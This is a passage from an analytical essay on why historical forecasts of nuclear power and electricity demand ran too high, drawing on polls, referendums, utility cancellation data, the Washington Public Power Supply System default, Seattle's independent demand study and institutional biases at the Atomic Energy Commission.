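| | Average after the accident, to mid-1981 | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| More plants (Harris) | Average before the accident | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| | Average after the accident, to mid-1981 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| New nuclear plant in this area | 1971 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
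| | 1975 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| | 1978 | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| | 1980 | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Nuclear plant within five miles (Gallup) | 1976 | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| | April 1979 | 33% | 60% | 7% |

On the general question, Rankin and colleagues found no significant trend in the years before the accident. Resources, using the same two series, reported that opposition rose in the last few months before it. Both findings can be true, because a rise over a few months may not show up in a four-year trend.

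Local acceptance, by contrast, had been falling since 1971. In October 1978, five months before the Three Mile Island accident, Harris found a clear majority against a plant in respondents' own communities. Someone who extended that trend in 1978 would have had good reason to expect trouble over sites, even though nuclear power still had a comfortable lead on the national question.

The accident sharply reduced national support at first. In the Harris poll, supporters' lead over opponents fell from 26 percentage points to 1, recovered to 19 by August 1979, and was 12 the following January. The accident also gave the public a lot of information quickly. Nearly everyone had heard of the accident, and the undecided share fell from about 18% to 12%. Opposition rose by about 13 points and support fell by about 7, which fits Otway and colleagues' doubts better than the engineers' hope that better-informed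 people would be more favorable. This was not a very fair test, though, because most of the new information was about a reactor that had gone wrong.

The share of people who called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe barely changed, from 64% in October 1978 to 67% the week after the accident. Resources suggests that people interpreted the accident according to what they already believed. Supporters could point out that nobody had died, while opponents thought luck had prevented a catastrophe.

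Wording made a large difference. *Resources* compared twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety and found that opposition could shift by 40 points depending on the assurance offered. Between 67% and 75% approved of a pause until the safety questions were settled, but only 21–26% objected to more licenses if the government insisted on better standards. The number of choices mattered too. When pollsters in 1980 offered three options, about 30% wanted more plants, 45% wanted to run only the existing ones and 16% wanted to close them all. A majority therefore opposed building more, while the question with only two options still showed a narrow plurality in favor.

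The local questions are harder to interpret because, as Rankin and colleagues point out, a person who refuses a reactor within five miles might also refuse an aluminum smelter. That would explain high opposition, but it can't easily explain why opposition more than doubled in nine years, unless people had turned against local industry in general.

After Chernobyl, a lasting majority of Americans opposed new plants. Rosa cites a national poll from March 1999 in which 60% opposed building more nuclear plants and 26% favored it. Rosa overstates earlier support by writing that a vast majority had backed nuclear power before Three Mile Island, since support averaged between 51% and 57% in the two main polling series. Most Americans still expected nuclear power to be an important source of electricity in the future, so a forecaster who asked them what would happen, instead of what they wanted,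 would have got an optimistic answer.

### What voters did

Voters were more favorable to nuclear power than the local polls would suggest. In June 1976 Californians voted about two to one against Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted nuclear plants. Voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November.

The opponents still got much of what they wanted in California, because the legislature passed a law that year barring new plants until the country had dealt with nuclear waste and the reprocessing of used fuel. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), the law helped cause the cancellation of four planned reactors, two at Sundesert and two at Stanislaus. A forecaster who correctly predicted the vote could therefore have been wrong about whether the plants would be built.

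In 1980 voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected measures against nuclear power. Oregon's voters approved one, which blocked new plants until a federal waste site opened and required a vote on each new plant after that. Rankin and colleagues say that surveys taken beforehand would have predicted these results. They wrote after the votes, so their claim is weaker evidence than a published prediction, but it suggests that short-range forecasts of opposition were possible.

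European referendums had more direct effects. In November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected starting up the country's only nuclear plant, which was already finished. In March 1980, Swedes chose among three plans, all of which would eventually end nuclear power, and 58% backed the two that allowed 12 reactors to run in the meantime. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted by large majorities to repeal laws that helped the government build nuclear plants, and Italy soon gave up nuclear power.

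These votes decided what happened in particular countries, but they explain little of the worldwide shortfall. Austria's plant had a capacity of about 0.7 GW, while the IAEA's forecast for 2000 was more than 3,200 GW too high. Italy's abandoned plans could also have closed only a small part of that gap.

### Experts, activists and a possible veto

In October 1980, Cohen and Lichter mailed a questionnaire to 472 of the people with the most influence over American nuclear policy, including utility executives, bankers, regulators, members of Congress, outside experts and the heads of activist groups. They received 274 replies and reported the results in *Nuclear Power* in 1983.

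Among the outside experts, 95% supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. In a separate survey of 279 energy scientists, the figures were almost identical. All 12 activist leaders wanted to halt development at once, and two-thirds of them wanted to dismantle existing plants. The activists gave priority to environmental, social and moral considerations, while every other group put technical and economic ones first. Cohen and Lichter concluded that cost-benefit studies would never persuade the activists. They also suspected that the activists' views on particular dangers were as much a result of their opposition as a cause of it.

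The makeup of the sample may have skewed the results. Industry supplied 127 of the 274 replies, only 27% of those asked in Congress responded, and the outside experts included scientists at national laboratories and consultants to nuclear firms, whose work often depended on the technology. But the agreement extended well beyond industry, and selection alone is unlikely to have produced it.

The survey also recorded forecasts from both sides that can now be checked. Majorities in every group except the activists expected US energy needs to rise by 50–100% by 2000, while half the activists expected no increase. Actual energy use rose by about 26%, so the activists' figure and the low end of the majorities' range were wrong by about the same amount. The activists did worse on sources of supply. None expected nuclear fission to make a major contribution by 2000, when it supplied about a fifth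 of the country's electricity, and 42% expected solar heat to make one.

Cohen and Lichter argue that the activists had gained "a kind of veto power", helped by a sympathetic press and the public's change of mind. The survey can't test this, because it measured people's opinions, not their influence. The timing also fits their argument poorly. New orders had nearly stopped four years before Three Mile Island, but Cohen and Lichter begin from the absence of orders after the accident.

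### How much of the shortfall opposition explains

US utilities ordered 28 reactors in 1974 and four in 1975. Majority public opposition can't have caused the drop, because 55% of people in the 1975 survey said they would still accept a nuclear plant in their own area.

Most explanations given at the time for nuclear plant delays and cancellations concerned money and demand. The American Nuclear Society, in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, quotes a government report that attributed the deferral of about half of all nuclear projects in late 1974 to "worsening financial conditions" and lower demand forecasts. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists slower growth in demand and difficulty raising money alongside regulation, construction problems and doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power.

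The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for all 100 reactors that utilities cancelled between 1972 and 1982. Most cancellations had more than one:

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Regulatory changes and uncertainty | 38 |
| Nuclear power no longer the cheaper choice | 18 |

The agency mentioned opponents or the California law in its notes on only eight reactors. Utilities supplied many of the explanations in these notes, and they had some reason to blame unforeseeable events, because regulators let them recover only prudently incurred costs. But the demand figures agree with the load forecasts that the same utilities had been cutting every year.

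The plant at Hartsville, Tennessee, is a useful case because public opposition and financing problems, two of the rival explanations for cancellations, were largely absent. A survey before construction found that most local people favored the plant, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility building it, had no trouble raising money. The utility still cancelled two of the four reactors in 1982 because it no longer expected to need them.

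The case that opposition mattered is stronger than a count of stated reasons suggests, because opponents didn't need a majority to change the rules for the whole industry. In 1971, when most Americans still supported nuclear power, a small citizens' group sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and a federal court ruled that the AEC had "made a mockery" of the new environmental law. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* reports that the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, declined to appeal and promised to assess the full environmental impact of nuclear plants, the alternatives and the need for the power.

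The *National Energy Outlook* (1976) explains how a single objector could, at the time, hold up a license until a court settled the suit. Such delays made plants more expensive. Curry and colleagues add that opposition made investors nervous, which could make it harder to raise money. If so, opposition indirectly caused some of the cancellations that utilities blamed on regulation, finance or lost cost advantage.

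The difference between nuclear and coal plants is some evidence for this. In 1974–75 utilities deferred or cancelled 67.5% of their planned nuclear capacity and 30% of their planned coal capacity, although both faced the same fall in demand and the same tight credit. If demand and credit alone would have cut nuclear plans by the same 30%, more than half of the nuclear cutback had some cause specific to nuclear power. Over the whole period to 1982, utilities cancelled about 110 GW of nuclear plants and only 23 GW of fossil-fuel plants.

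Besides facing opposition, reactors cost more and took longer to build than other power plants, so a utility short of cash could save the most by cutting them first. The Energy Information Administration explained the difference this way. It also judged that the regulatory climate alone was not enough reason to cancel a plant, but that it could raise costs and delays until cancelling was justified. In 1976 the *National Energy Outlook* already described the relative importance of these causes as widely debated, and the data since then are not enough to measure each one's share precisely.

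Cancellations also account for less of the American shortfall than they seem to, because utilities never ordered most of the missing reactors. Even if utilities had completed every reactor ordered up to 1982, the country would have had 246 GW from them, less than a third of the 850 GW at the bottom of the AEC's range for 2000. Reaching 850 GW would have required heavy ordering through the late 1970s and 1980s, when utilities already had far more capacity than they needed. Opposition probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the collapse. *Nuclear reactions*, an article on attitudes and policy, points out that the loss of public trust after Three Mile Island worked against the industry's pressure for looser regulation.

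The Soviet bloc offers a rough check on the role of public opposition, since its governments allowed almost no organized opposition before Chernobyl. Goodman and Krymm expected the centrally planned economies to have 104 GW of nuclear capacity in 1985. They had roughly a third of that, about the same share of the forecast as the world as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because Goodman and Krymm derived part of the Soviet figure from the American program. But it shows that a forecast could be too high by a factor of three even in countries where protesters had no way to stop a plant.

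## The Pacific Northwest nuclear plants: two forecasts for one region

In the 1970s, public utilities in the Pacific Northwest began building five nuclear plants to prevent an electricity shortage they expected in the 1980s, but they finished only one. The case is useful for studying forecasting because federal investigators later questioned the people who had forecast the shortage, and Seattle commissioned its own forecast before deciding whether to help pay for two of the plants.

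The Pacific Northwest ran mostly on cheap hydroelectricity. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sold the power from federal dams on the Columbia River, and many small local utilities depended entirely on Bonneville. By the 1960s the good dam sites were running out. In October 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced a plan to add 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and more hydropower by 1990, at a cost of about $15 billion, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body.

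The planners expected demand to triple between 1970 and 1990, as GAO's *Region at the Crossroads* (1978) reports. That works out to

$$3^{1/20} - 1 \approx 5.6\%$$

a year. Demand in the region had been growing by 6.9% a year, so they had already allowed for some slowdown.

### Five plants begun, one finished

Bonneville could not legally build power plants, so the job went to the Washington Public Power Supply System, which a group of the state's public utilities had formed in 1957. For Plants 1, 2 and 3, Bonneville took on the debt through an arrangement called net billing. Each utility paid its share of a plant's costs, and Bonneville took the same amount off the utility's power bill. All of Bonneville's customers therefore paid for these plants through their rates, whether or not they ever ran.

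A 1972 tax ruling prevented later plants from using net billing. Eighty-eight utilities signed contracts for Plants 4 and 5 in July 1976, promising to pay even if the Supply System never finished the plants.

The figures below for Plants 1 to 3 come from the Council's history. Those for Plants 4 and 5 come from the SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988). (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets.)

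| Plant | Early cost estimate | Final cost or last estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $4.3 billion | Stopped in 1982 at 65% complete |
| 2 | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | Finished in 1984 |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion | Stopped in 1983 at 76% complete |
| 4 | $1.0 billion | $5.5 billion | Stopped in 1981 at about 16% complete |
| 5 | $1.2 billion | $6.3 billion | Stopped in 1981 at about 11% complete |

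The region completed two of the 20 nuclear plants in the 1968 plan: Plant 2 and the Trojan plant in Oregon, which closed in 1993.

### How Bonneville's figures came back to it

The forecasts that justified the plants came from the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee (PNUCC), an association of the region's utilities and large industrial customers. Each year the process went roughly like this:

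1. Bonneville forecast demand for the small utilities that generated no power of their own, including most of the 88 that later backed Plants 4 and 5.
2. These figures went to PNUCC as the small utilities' forecasts. Large utilities sent in their own, and Bonneville supplied figures for the aluminum smelters and other factories it served directly.
3. PNUCC checked the arithmetic and added everything up, with staff and computer time lent by Bonneville.
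4. PNUCC reported the total to Bonneville as the region's forecast, and Bonneville distributed it.
5. Bonneville warned the small utilities of the shortage that the forecast implied and urged them to sign up for new plants.

In November 1974 Bonneville's administrator, Donald Hodel, wrote that any utility needing more power in the mid-1980s would have to join Plants 4 and 5 "at this time". In June 1976 he gave formal notice that Bonneville might be unable to meet its customers' growing needs by the mid-1980s. A small utility could check this warning against the regional forecast, but that forecast was not a fully independent check because it relied partly on Bonneville's own figures.

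The SEC's figures give a rough idea of how much of the total was Bonneville's own. In early 1981 Bonneville cut its part of the forecast by 6.88%, or about 500 megawatts, which implies that its part was around 7,300 megawatts, about two-fifths of the regional total. (Other figures in the same report suggest a larger share.)

The circular process helps explain why so few people doubted the forecasts, because Bonneville's errors came back to it looking like the judgment of more than a hundred separate utilities. It doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high, since adding up honest figures in a roundabout way doesn't bias the total.

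The SEC staff listed several likely causes of error in PNUCC's forecasts, though they did not try to evaluate its methods. Many small utilities' only written guidance was a manual that Bonneville published in 1965 and did not replace until 1982. Some utilities ignored the effect of price on demand. If a company was considering sites in several districts for one new factory, each district's utility might include the factory in its forecast, a problem that has returned with data centers. For the factories that Bonneville served directly, the forecast used the amounts in their contracts.

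### Seven cuts in a row

The table shows PNUCC's successive forecasts of energy use for the year 1981–82 in average megawatts (the energy used over the year divided by the hours in it). Actual use was 15,105 average megawatts.

| Forecast made in | Average megawatts | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 | 27% |
| 1975 | 18,492 | 22% |
| 1976 | 18,234 | 21% |
| 1977 | 17,789 | 18% |
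| 1978 | 17,555 | 16% |
| 1979 | 17,298 | 15% |
| 1980 | 16,993 | 12% |
| 1981 | 16,105 | 7% |

Utilities across the country were cutting their forecasts in the same way. After seven or eight years, the region's 1974 forecast was about 4,100 megawatts, or 27%, too high. That error was modest next to those in the nuclear forecasts, but it was enough to change what the region needed to build. *Public Power History*, published by the Public Power Council, an association of the region's public utilities, says that shortages of 2,000 to 4,000 megawatts were predicted for the 1980s, so the error could account for the whole shortage. The error was also about as large as the output of all five plants would have been if the other three had run as much of the time as planners expected of Plants 4 and 5.

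The forecasters were also slow to correct their starting point. In 1980 they forecast demand of 16,293 megawatts for 1980–81, almost 10% more than the 14,866 the region had used in 1979–80.

In late 1979, Bonneville's staff compared ten years of its forecasts with actual use and recommended several ways to correct the bias, but managers made no decision. The staff repeated the study the next autumn, which led to the 6.88% cut. That cut accounted for about half of the reduction in PNUCC's 1981 forecast. In total, the forecast for 1981–82 fell by 1,736 megawatts, including power that Bonneville could interrupt, which the table leaves out. Plants 4 and 5 together would have produced about 1,700 megawatts on average, so this one revision removed about as much demand as they were meant to serve.

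PNUCC's summary tables were dated March 16, 1981. The next day the Supply System sold another $200 million of bonds for Plants 4 and 5, using a prospectus that still gave the 1980 forecast. The SEC staff did not establish that the Supply System or its engineers had the new figures. But every earlier prospectus had replaced the old forecast with the new one without mentioning that the forecasts kept falling, so an investor who read only the latest prospectus could not see the decline.

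Even the 1981 forecast proved too high. It predicted demand of about 22,500 megawatts in 1990–91. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Economic and Demand Forecasts* puts the load in 1994 at about 19,650 megawatts, even though that figure covers a somewhat larger area.

### "Tight but attainable"

The Supply System's cost estimates were too low partly because its managers wanted demanding targets. They called their budgets "tight but attainable" and thought looser ones would be self-fulfilling. This is a defensible way to manage contractors, but the Supply System also presented these figures to bond buyers as the amount needed to finish the plants.

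Bonneville had to set its rates to cover Plants 1, 2 and 3, so it wanted to know what they were likely to cost. At its request, the Supply System hired consultants to estimate the chance of meeting each budget and schedule. In December 1977 they gave Plant 2 a 3–7% chance of staying within its budget. A month later they put the chance of finishing on schedule at 20% for Plant 1, zero for Plant 2 and 6% for Plant 3. They suggested two budgets, one as a target for managers, with a 20% chance of being met, and one for raising money, with an 80% chance of being met.

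The Supply System kept a single budget. In 1979, under pressure from Bonneville, it chose figures with an estimated 50% chance of being met, but cost overruns soon made them obsolete. In the summer of 1980 it went back to figures with about a 20% chance, totaling $15.9 billion for the five plants. When it sold bonds for Plants 4 and 5 that July, it did not tell investors about the 20% estimate.

The analysts thought the budget needed about $1.5 billion more to have a 50% chance of being enough. By May 1981 the cost estimate had risen by $7.8 billion, of which strikes, a crane collapse and a few other specific events explained about $1.4 billion. Even without those events, the larger budget would have fallen almost $5 billion short within a year. The risk analysis was a better guide than the budget, but it also understated the uncertainty.

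In November 1980 the staff spent a week re-estimating the whole program and arrived at $20.4 billion. The managing director, Robert Ferguson, rejected both the figure and the method, and announced an increase of only $1.38 billion for specific events. He had some reason for caution, because his head of budget reviews had little confidence in a figure produced so quickly. But the rejected estimate was much closer than the published one to the budget that followed six months later, though still more than $3 billion below it.

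For Plants 4 and 5 alone, the cost estimate rose from an initial $2.25 billion to almost $12 billion in May 1981. By then the Supply System had borrowed $2.25 billion for them, as much as the original estimate of their entire cost. It was also borrowing to pay the interest on its earlier bonds, so every delay made the plants more expensive. Martorelli (2022), in the magazine Financial History, writes that the Supply System lacked the experience to manage such large projects. It had previously built only a small dam and a power station attached to an existing reactor.

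The rising costs also affected demand. Bonneville raised its rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, largely to pay for Plants 1, 2 and 3, and power became more than six times as expensive. Forecasters who ignored prices therefore left out an effect of the plants their forecasts supported. These increases can't explain the earlier errors, however, because the 1974 forecast was already 12% too high for 1978–79, before the first increase.

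### The default

The Supply System stopped work on Plants 4 and 5 in May 1981 and abandoned them the following January. In 1983 it defaulted on the $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in US history.

Poor forecasts helped lead to the plants' cancellation, but the immediate cause of the default was a court ruling. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court held that the state's public utilities, which were responsible for more than 68% of the Supply System's share of the costs, had lacked the authority to sign the contracts. State law did not let them promise to pay for plants they would not own and might never get power from. That reasoning would have applied even if demand had tripled as forecast.

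The forecasts alone did not cause the default. Plants 1 and 3 came out of the same planning and also had large overruns, and the Supply System finished neither, but the courts upheld their net-billing contracts and Bonneville kept paying the bondholders. Still, the 88 utilities would probably have had less reason to fight their contracts if they had needed the power and been able to afford it.

### Seattle's forecast

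In 1975 Seattle was considering a 10% share of Plants 4 and 5. The Washington Environmental Council, a campaign group, sued, and agreed to drop the case if the city commissioned an independent study of its future demand. According to Nuclear Free Northwest's *Energy 1990*, the city's utility, Seattle City Light, carried out the study with five consulting firms, a citizens' committee and the city's planning office. The study was therefore not entirely independent of the people who would have bought the power.

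The study, *Energy 1990*, differed from the regional forecast mainly by assuming that people would use less electricity as the price rose and by treating conservation as an alternative to new plants. PNUCC's members mostly assumed that power was so cheap that nobody would react to a small price increase, though at low prices an extra cent per kilowatt-hour is a large percentage increase.

In July 1976, the month the 88 utilities signed, Seattle's City Council voted against joining. According to GAO, the cost of nuclear power was one of its main reasons. A 10% share would have cost about $225 million on the early estimate and nearly $1.2 billion by 1981.

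The City Council adopted a conservation policy instead. *Seattle's Energy 1990*, an article in the magazine *Public Power*, says the city had to meet half its growth in demand through conservation and gives a target of 230 megawatts. If that target was half the growth expected by 1990, the city was planning for about 460 megawatts of growth. Given the size of Seattle's load, demand would have grown by roughly 2–3% a year before conservation and 1–2% after it. PNUCC was forecasting nearly 5% a year for the region.

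City Light's later records suggest that even this was cautious. *2017 Retail Sales Forecast* (Croff, 2018) charts the city's load from 1972 to 2017, which stayed between 800 and 1,200 average megawatts. Growth over those 45 years therefore averaged at most 0.9% a year. At PNUCC's rate, demand would have doubled between 1975 and 1990.

People outside Seattle also doubted the regional forecast. In July 1976 the engineering firm Skidmore, Owings and Merrill told Bonneville that conservation could replace at least 11 large plants at about a sixth of the cost. Bonneville held the report back until October, after the 88 utilities had signed, and then criticized it, arguing that the region was already conserving more than the firm had assumed and that some of the proposed programs were unlikely to happen. By 1977, forecasts of growth in the region's demand ranged from 0.47% to 4.5% a year. The lowest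 came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which assumed strict efficiency standards, and the highest came from PNUCC. GAO calculated in 1978 that, with growth of 2.7% a year and moderate conservation, the plants already approved would be enough until 1995.

The 88 utilities relied largely on the same forecast, so their errors don't count as 88 separate failures. A simple low guess in 1976 would also have looked as good as Seattle's forecast. The region was unusual in having the country's cheapest electricity and in using about a quarter of it for aluminum smelters, so higher prices may have reduced demand more there than they would have elsewhere.

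Later forecasts for the region used methods closer to Seattle's. In 1980 Congress created the planning body that is now the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which combines end-use and econometric models and publishes a range instead of a single figure. Electricity sales in 1994 were well within the main range of its 1983 forecast but above that of its 1986 forecast. By 1986 the timber and aluminum industries had weakened, and the forecasters did not foresee how fast high-technology firms would grow. When they later ran an updated version of the models with actual economic data and fuel prices, the results were within 1.6% of actual demand in every year from 1981 to 1994.

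## How institutions shaped their forecasts

Other forecasters besides Bonneville also had something to gain from a high number. An agency may be promoting the technology whose growth it forecasts, or it may need a large figure to justify a budget. Its planners may fear a shortage far more than a surplus. Its experts may also expect rapid growth because everyone they work with expects it, without anyone distorting the figures. Each of these pushes forecasts upward, so we can't tell from the size of an error which of them caused it. For that we need evidence from letters, budgets, rival calculations and people's recollections.

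### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until January 1975. Its Forecasting Branch produced *Nuclear power 1973-2000*, so the agency was predicting the success of its own program, much as AI companies do when they forecast progress in the products they sell.

In his March 1962 *Letter to the Chairman, Atomic Energy Commission*, President Kennedy asked the commission for a "new and hard look" at the role of nuclear power in the economy. He added that its development programs should continue during the study and, where appropriate, expand. The commission was therefore reviewing its own field and had been assured that the review would not interrupt its work.

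The result was the Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962). In the covering letter to Kennedy, the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, disclosed that the commission had not tried to assess how much major research efforts might improve other sources of energy. The comparison therefore favored nuclear power, because the commission did count on research to improve reactors.

Craig and colleagues go further and say the commission designed its 1962 forecast to sell nuclear plants. By their account, the commission assumed electricity use would keep growing as it had, made optimistic assumptions about costs and used judgment to set nuclear power's growing share. Craig worked for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes nuclear power. The covering letter supports only a milder version of the charge.

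The AEC's promotion of nuclear power also doesn't explain the timing of the errors well. The 1962 forecast of US nuclear capacity in 1980, almost certainly the AEC's own, was too low, but by 1971 the forecast for 1980 had nearly quadrupled. The AEC promoted nuclear power throughout this period, so promotion alone can't explain the change. The wave of orders from utilities in the late 1960s explains it better.

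### The breeder reactor and its budget

The AEC made the breeder reactor its top civilian priority in the mid-1960s, before it completed the first of three cost-benefit analyses in 1968. By the 1974 fiscal year the program took about half of the federal energy research budget, according to *Breeder reactor in the U.S.* (Bupp and Derian, 1974). The next year ERDA, which had inherited the program, planned to spend more than $490 million on breeders, more than on fossil fuels, solar, geothermal, conservation and advanced research combined.

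The case for this spending depended on a forecast that electricity demand would keep growing fast and that reactors would supply much of it. Those reactors would then use up the cheap uranium, and a reactor that made more fuel than it used would eventually save money. If demand grew more slowly, cheap uranium would last longer and the savings would come later or not at all. Lowering the demand forecast would therefore have weakened the AEC's argument for its main research program.

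All three analyses found that the benefits exceeded the costs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged the draft of the last one inadequate, largely because of its cost-benefit section. Cochran, Speth and Tamplin (1975), in *Bypassing the Breeder*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, then redid the calculation. They kept the AEC's method and replaced its assumptions, of which three mattered most:

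- The AEC assumed that a breeder would at first cost $100 more per kilowatt than an ordinary reactor and that experience would remove the difference by 2000. It expected no such learning for ordinary reactors. The critics kept the difference at $100.
- The AEC's projection had the country using more than 15 times as much electricity in 2020 as in 1975, which means growth of about 6% a year for 45 years. The critics halved the figure for 2020.
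- The critics assumed more plentiful uranium, using a supply estimate that the AEC had treated as an optimistic case.

With these changes, every $10 spent on developing the breeder would return $1 or less in cheaper energy. The timing of the savings did much of the damage. On the critics' figures, breeders would not become cheaper than ordinary reactors until after 2010, and both sides discounted future money at 10% a year. A dollar saved in 2010 was therefore worth

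$$\frac{1}{1.10^{35}} \approx 0.036$$

dollars in 1975, or less than four cents.

After utilities began cancelling reactors, the AEC adopted lower demand and a later start for breeders in the introduction to its final impact statement, but it kept the old assumptions in the cost-benefit analysis. When Cochran and colleagues put the new assumptions into the AEC's calculation and changed nothing else, the net benefit fell to zero. The introduction shows that the AEC had noticed the slowdown. Haste could explain why the analysis still used the old assumptions, but the discrepancy is the best evidence from this period that budget concerns kept a forecast high.

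The Natural Resources Defense Council opposed breeders mainly because they would put large amounts of plutonium, the material of nuclear weapons, into commercial use. But people without that motive also doubted the economics. Bupp and Derian calculated that breeders could compete only if they cost at most $50 more per kilowatt than ordinary reactors and uranium rose above $50 a pound. Chow's study for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* (1975), seriously questioned the AEC's analyses. According to Joskow, the economists in Landsberg's 1979 group concluded that breeders would not be economical for many years. The estimated cost of the main demonstration project, at Clinch River in Tennessee, rose from $700 million in 1973 to $1.7 billion in 1975, and Congress ended the project in 1983.

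Politicians could also publish the forecast they wanted. Within a month of the embargo, President Nixon announced Project Independence, with a graph that showed US oil imports falling to zero by 1980. Craig and colleagues, one of whom was working in Washington at the time, say the graph had little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

An honest forecast can also be used for promotion, because officials choose which studies to publicize. In April 1977 the CIA finished a classified study of world energy that happened to support President Carter's energy plan. The administration quickly declassified most of it and publicized it widely, which astonished the analysts who had written it. A large international study with a similar message came out a month later, but Carter never used it.

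### Fear of shortage

A utility that runs out of power gets blamed for the blackouts, while the cost of an unneeded plant mostly shows up later as a small increase in many people's bills. Planners therefore had a reason to err on the high side in forecasting demand, even if they had no interest in nuclear power. By the late 1970s the public was also worried about energy shortages. Joskow recalls growing shortages of natural gas, fresh memories of the gasoline lines of 1973–74, and a popular belief that the world was running out of energy. *Reassembling Energy Policy*, Aykut's history of forecasting in Germany and France, describes similar worries in West Germany, where demand forecasts warned of an "energy gap" if the government did not act.

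How much error could such caution explain? Take the Pacific Northwest's 1974 forecast, which was 27% too high for 1981–82. Suppose the planners privately had the right central estimate and thought their errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%. They would then have chosen a level 2.7 standard deviations above what they expected, which demand had only about a 0.35% chance of exceeding. By the rule for weighing shortage against surplus, that choice makes sense only if a shortage is

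$$\frac{0.9965}{0.0035} \approx 285$$

times as costly as an equal surplus. With a standard deviation of 20%, the ratio falls to about 10, which is less absurd. So caution could account for the whole error only if the planners either dreaded shortages to an extraordinary degree or were much less certain than their single published figure suggested. More likely it accounts for a few percentage points.

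Auffhammer (2005), in *The Rationality Of EIA Forecasts Under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss*, tested annual forecasts from the Energy Information Administration for this kind of lean. Forecasters who consider errors in both directions equally bad should make errors that average about zero over time, but those who consider one direction worse can rationally lean the other way. Auffhammer found strong evidence of such asymmetry for oil, coal and gas prices, natural gas consumption, GDP and energy intensity. That list does not include total energy use or electricity demand, so the finding only weakly supports the idea that fear of shortage raised demand forecasts. A run of surprises in one direction can also look like a preference, especially in only a couple of decades of data.

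### What experts took for granted

Around 1980 Martin Greenberger and three collaborators surveyed close to 200 influential people in US energy policy for the book *Caught Unawares* (1983). They first sorted them with a questionnaire about attitudes. "Traditionalists" favored growth, nuclear power and deregulation, and were skeptical about solar energy in the near term. "Reformists" cared more about the environment and conservation and opposed relying mainly on nuclear power. Both groups then graded the best-known energy studies of the 1970s from A to E. These are some of the average grades, as Craig and colleagues reproduce them:

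| Study | Quality: traditionalists | Quality: reformists | Influence: traditionalists | Influence: reformists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovins, soft path | E | A− | A | A− |
| Ford Foundation project, 1974 | D | A− | A | A− |
| Stobaugh and Yergin, 1979 | D | A | A | A |
| Project Independence report | C | E | C | D |
| ERDA's research plans, 1975–76 | D | E | D | D |
| Resources for the Future (Schurr), 1979 | A | B− | D | E |
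| Ford Foundation (Landsberg), 1979 | A | A | D | C |

The three studies that divided the groups most all argued for conservation or renewable energy. One of them, by Stobaugh and Yergin, came from Harvard Business School. On nine of the 12 studies in the full list, the groups were no more than two grades apart, so outlook did not fully determine the grades. The groups also agreed fairly well about how influential the studies were, and thought the careful studies of 1979 had little influence.

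The traditionalists gave their lowest grade to Lovins, whose forecast of total energy use in 2000 came within 3% of the actual figure. The grade could still be fair, because they were judging his analysis, and his forecast of the fuel mix was far off. But William Hogan, one of Greenberger's collaborators, later conceded in *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy* that Lovins's criticism of formal models was "largely accurate" and that the models had trouble adapting once electricity prices began to rise instead of fall.

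The survey suggests how an institution could produce high forecasts without anyone ordering them. A department full of traditionalists would have judged a low-demand study to be technically weak and ignored it in good faith. Ascher notes that officials tend to find a forecast useful when it agrees with what they already believe. Forecasters are also tempted to understate their uncertainty to stay credible. The grades can't show how people came to their outlook, though, such as whether someone favored nuclear power because of a job in the industry or took the job because they already favored it.

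*The Politics of Energy Forecasting* (Baumgartner and Midttun, 1987) collects case studies of Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and the IIASA world model. It concludes that every modeler has to start from assumptions, and that ideology, economic interests and political needs influence those assumptions, as does scientific practice. According to Aykut's summary of the book, the way forecasting was organized also mattered, because government committees and public scenario exercises could either hold an existing policy network together or break it up. Case studies like these show how interests influenced forecasts, but they don't measure how much capacity those interests added to the forecasts.

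West Germany shows that rival interests don't necessarily correct a shared belief. One political alliance wanted to protect domestic coal, and another wanted nuclear power. The economic institutes that made the forecasts had close ties to industry and government, and their models assumed a tight link between energy demand and economic growth. Neither alliance had much reason to question that link, since both wanted to sell into a growing market. They argued over which fuel should supply the country, and demand went largely unexamined until the late 1970s.

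### France

France is the best example of what happens when a government acts on a forecast. An official commission, PEON, published forecasts of electricity use. The figures below, in billions of kilowatt-hours, come from *Nuclear Power: the great illusion*, a report by Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power.

| Year of forecast | For 1985 | For 1990 | For 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
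| 1964 | 410 | | |
| 1973 | 400 | | 750 |
| 1976 | 365 | | |
| 1979 | | 400–450 | 530–700 |
| Actual use | 303 | 349 | 430 |

The 1973 forecast for 2000, which helped launch the country's large nuclear program, was 74% too high, about as far off as Lane's 1977 forecast of US electricity generation.

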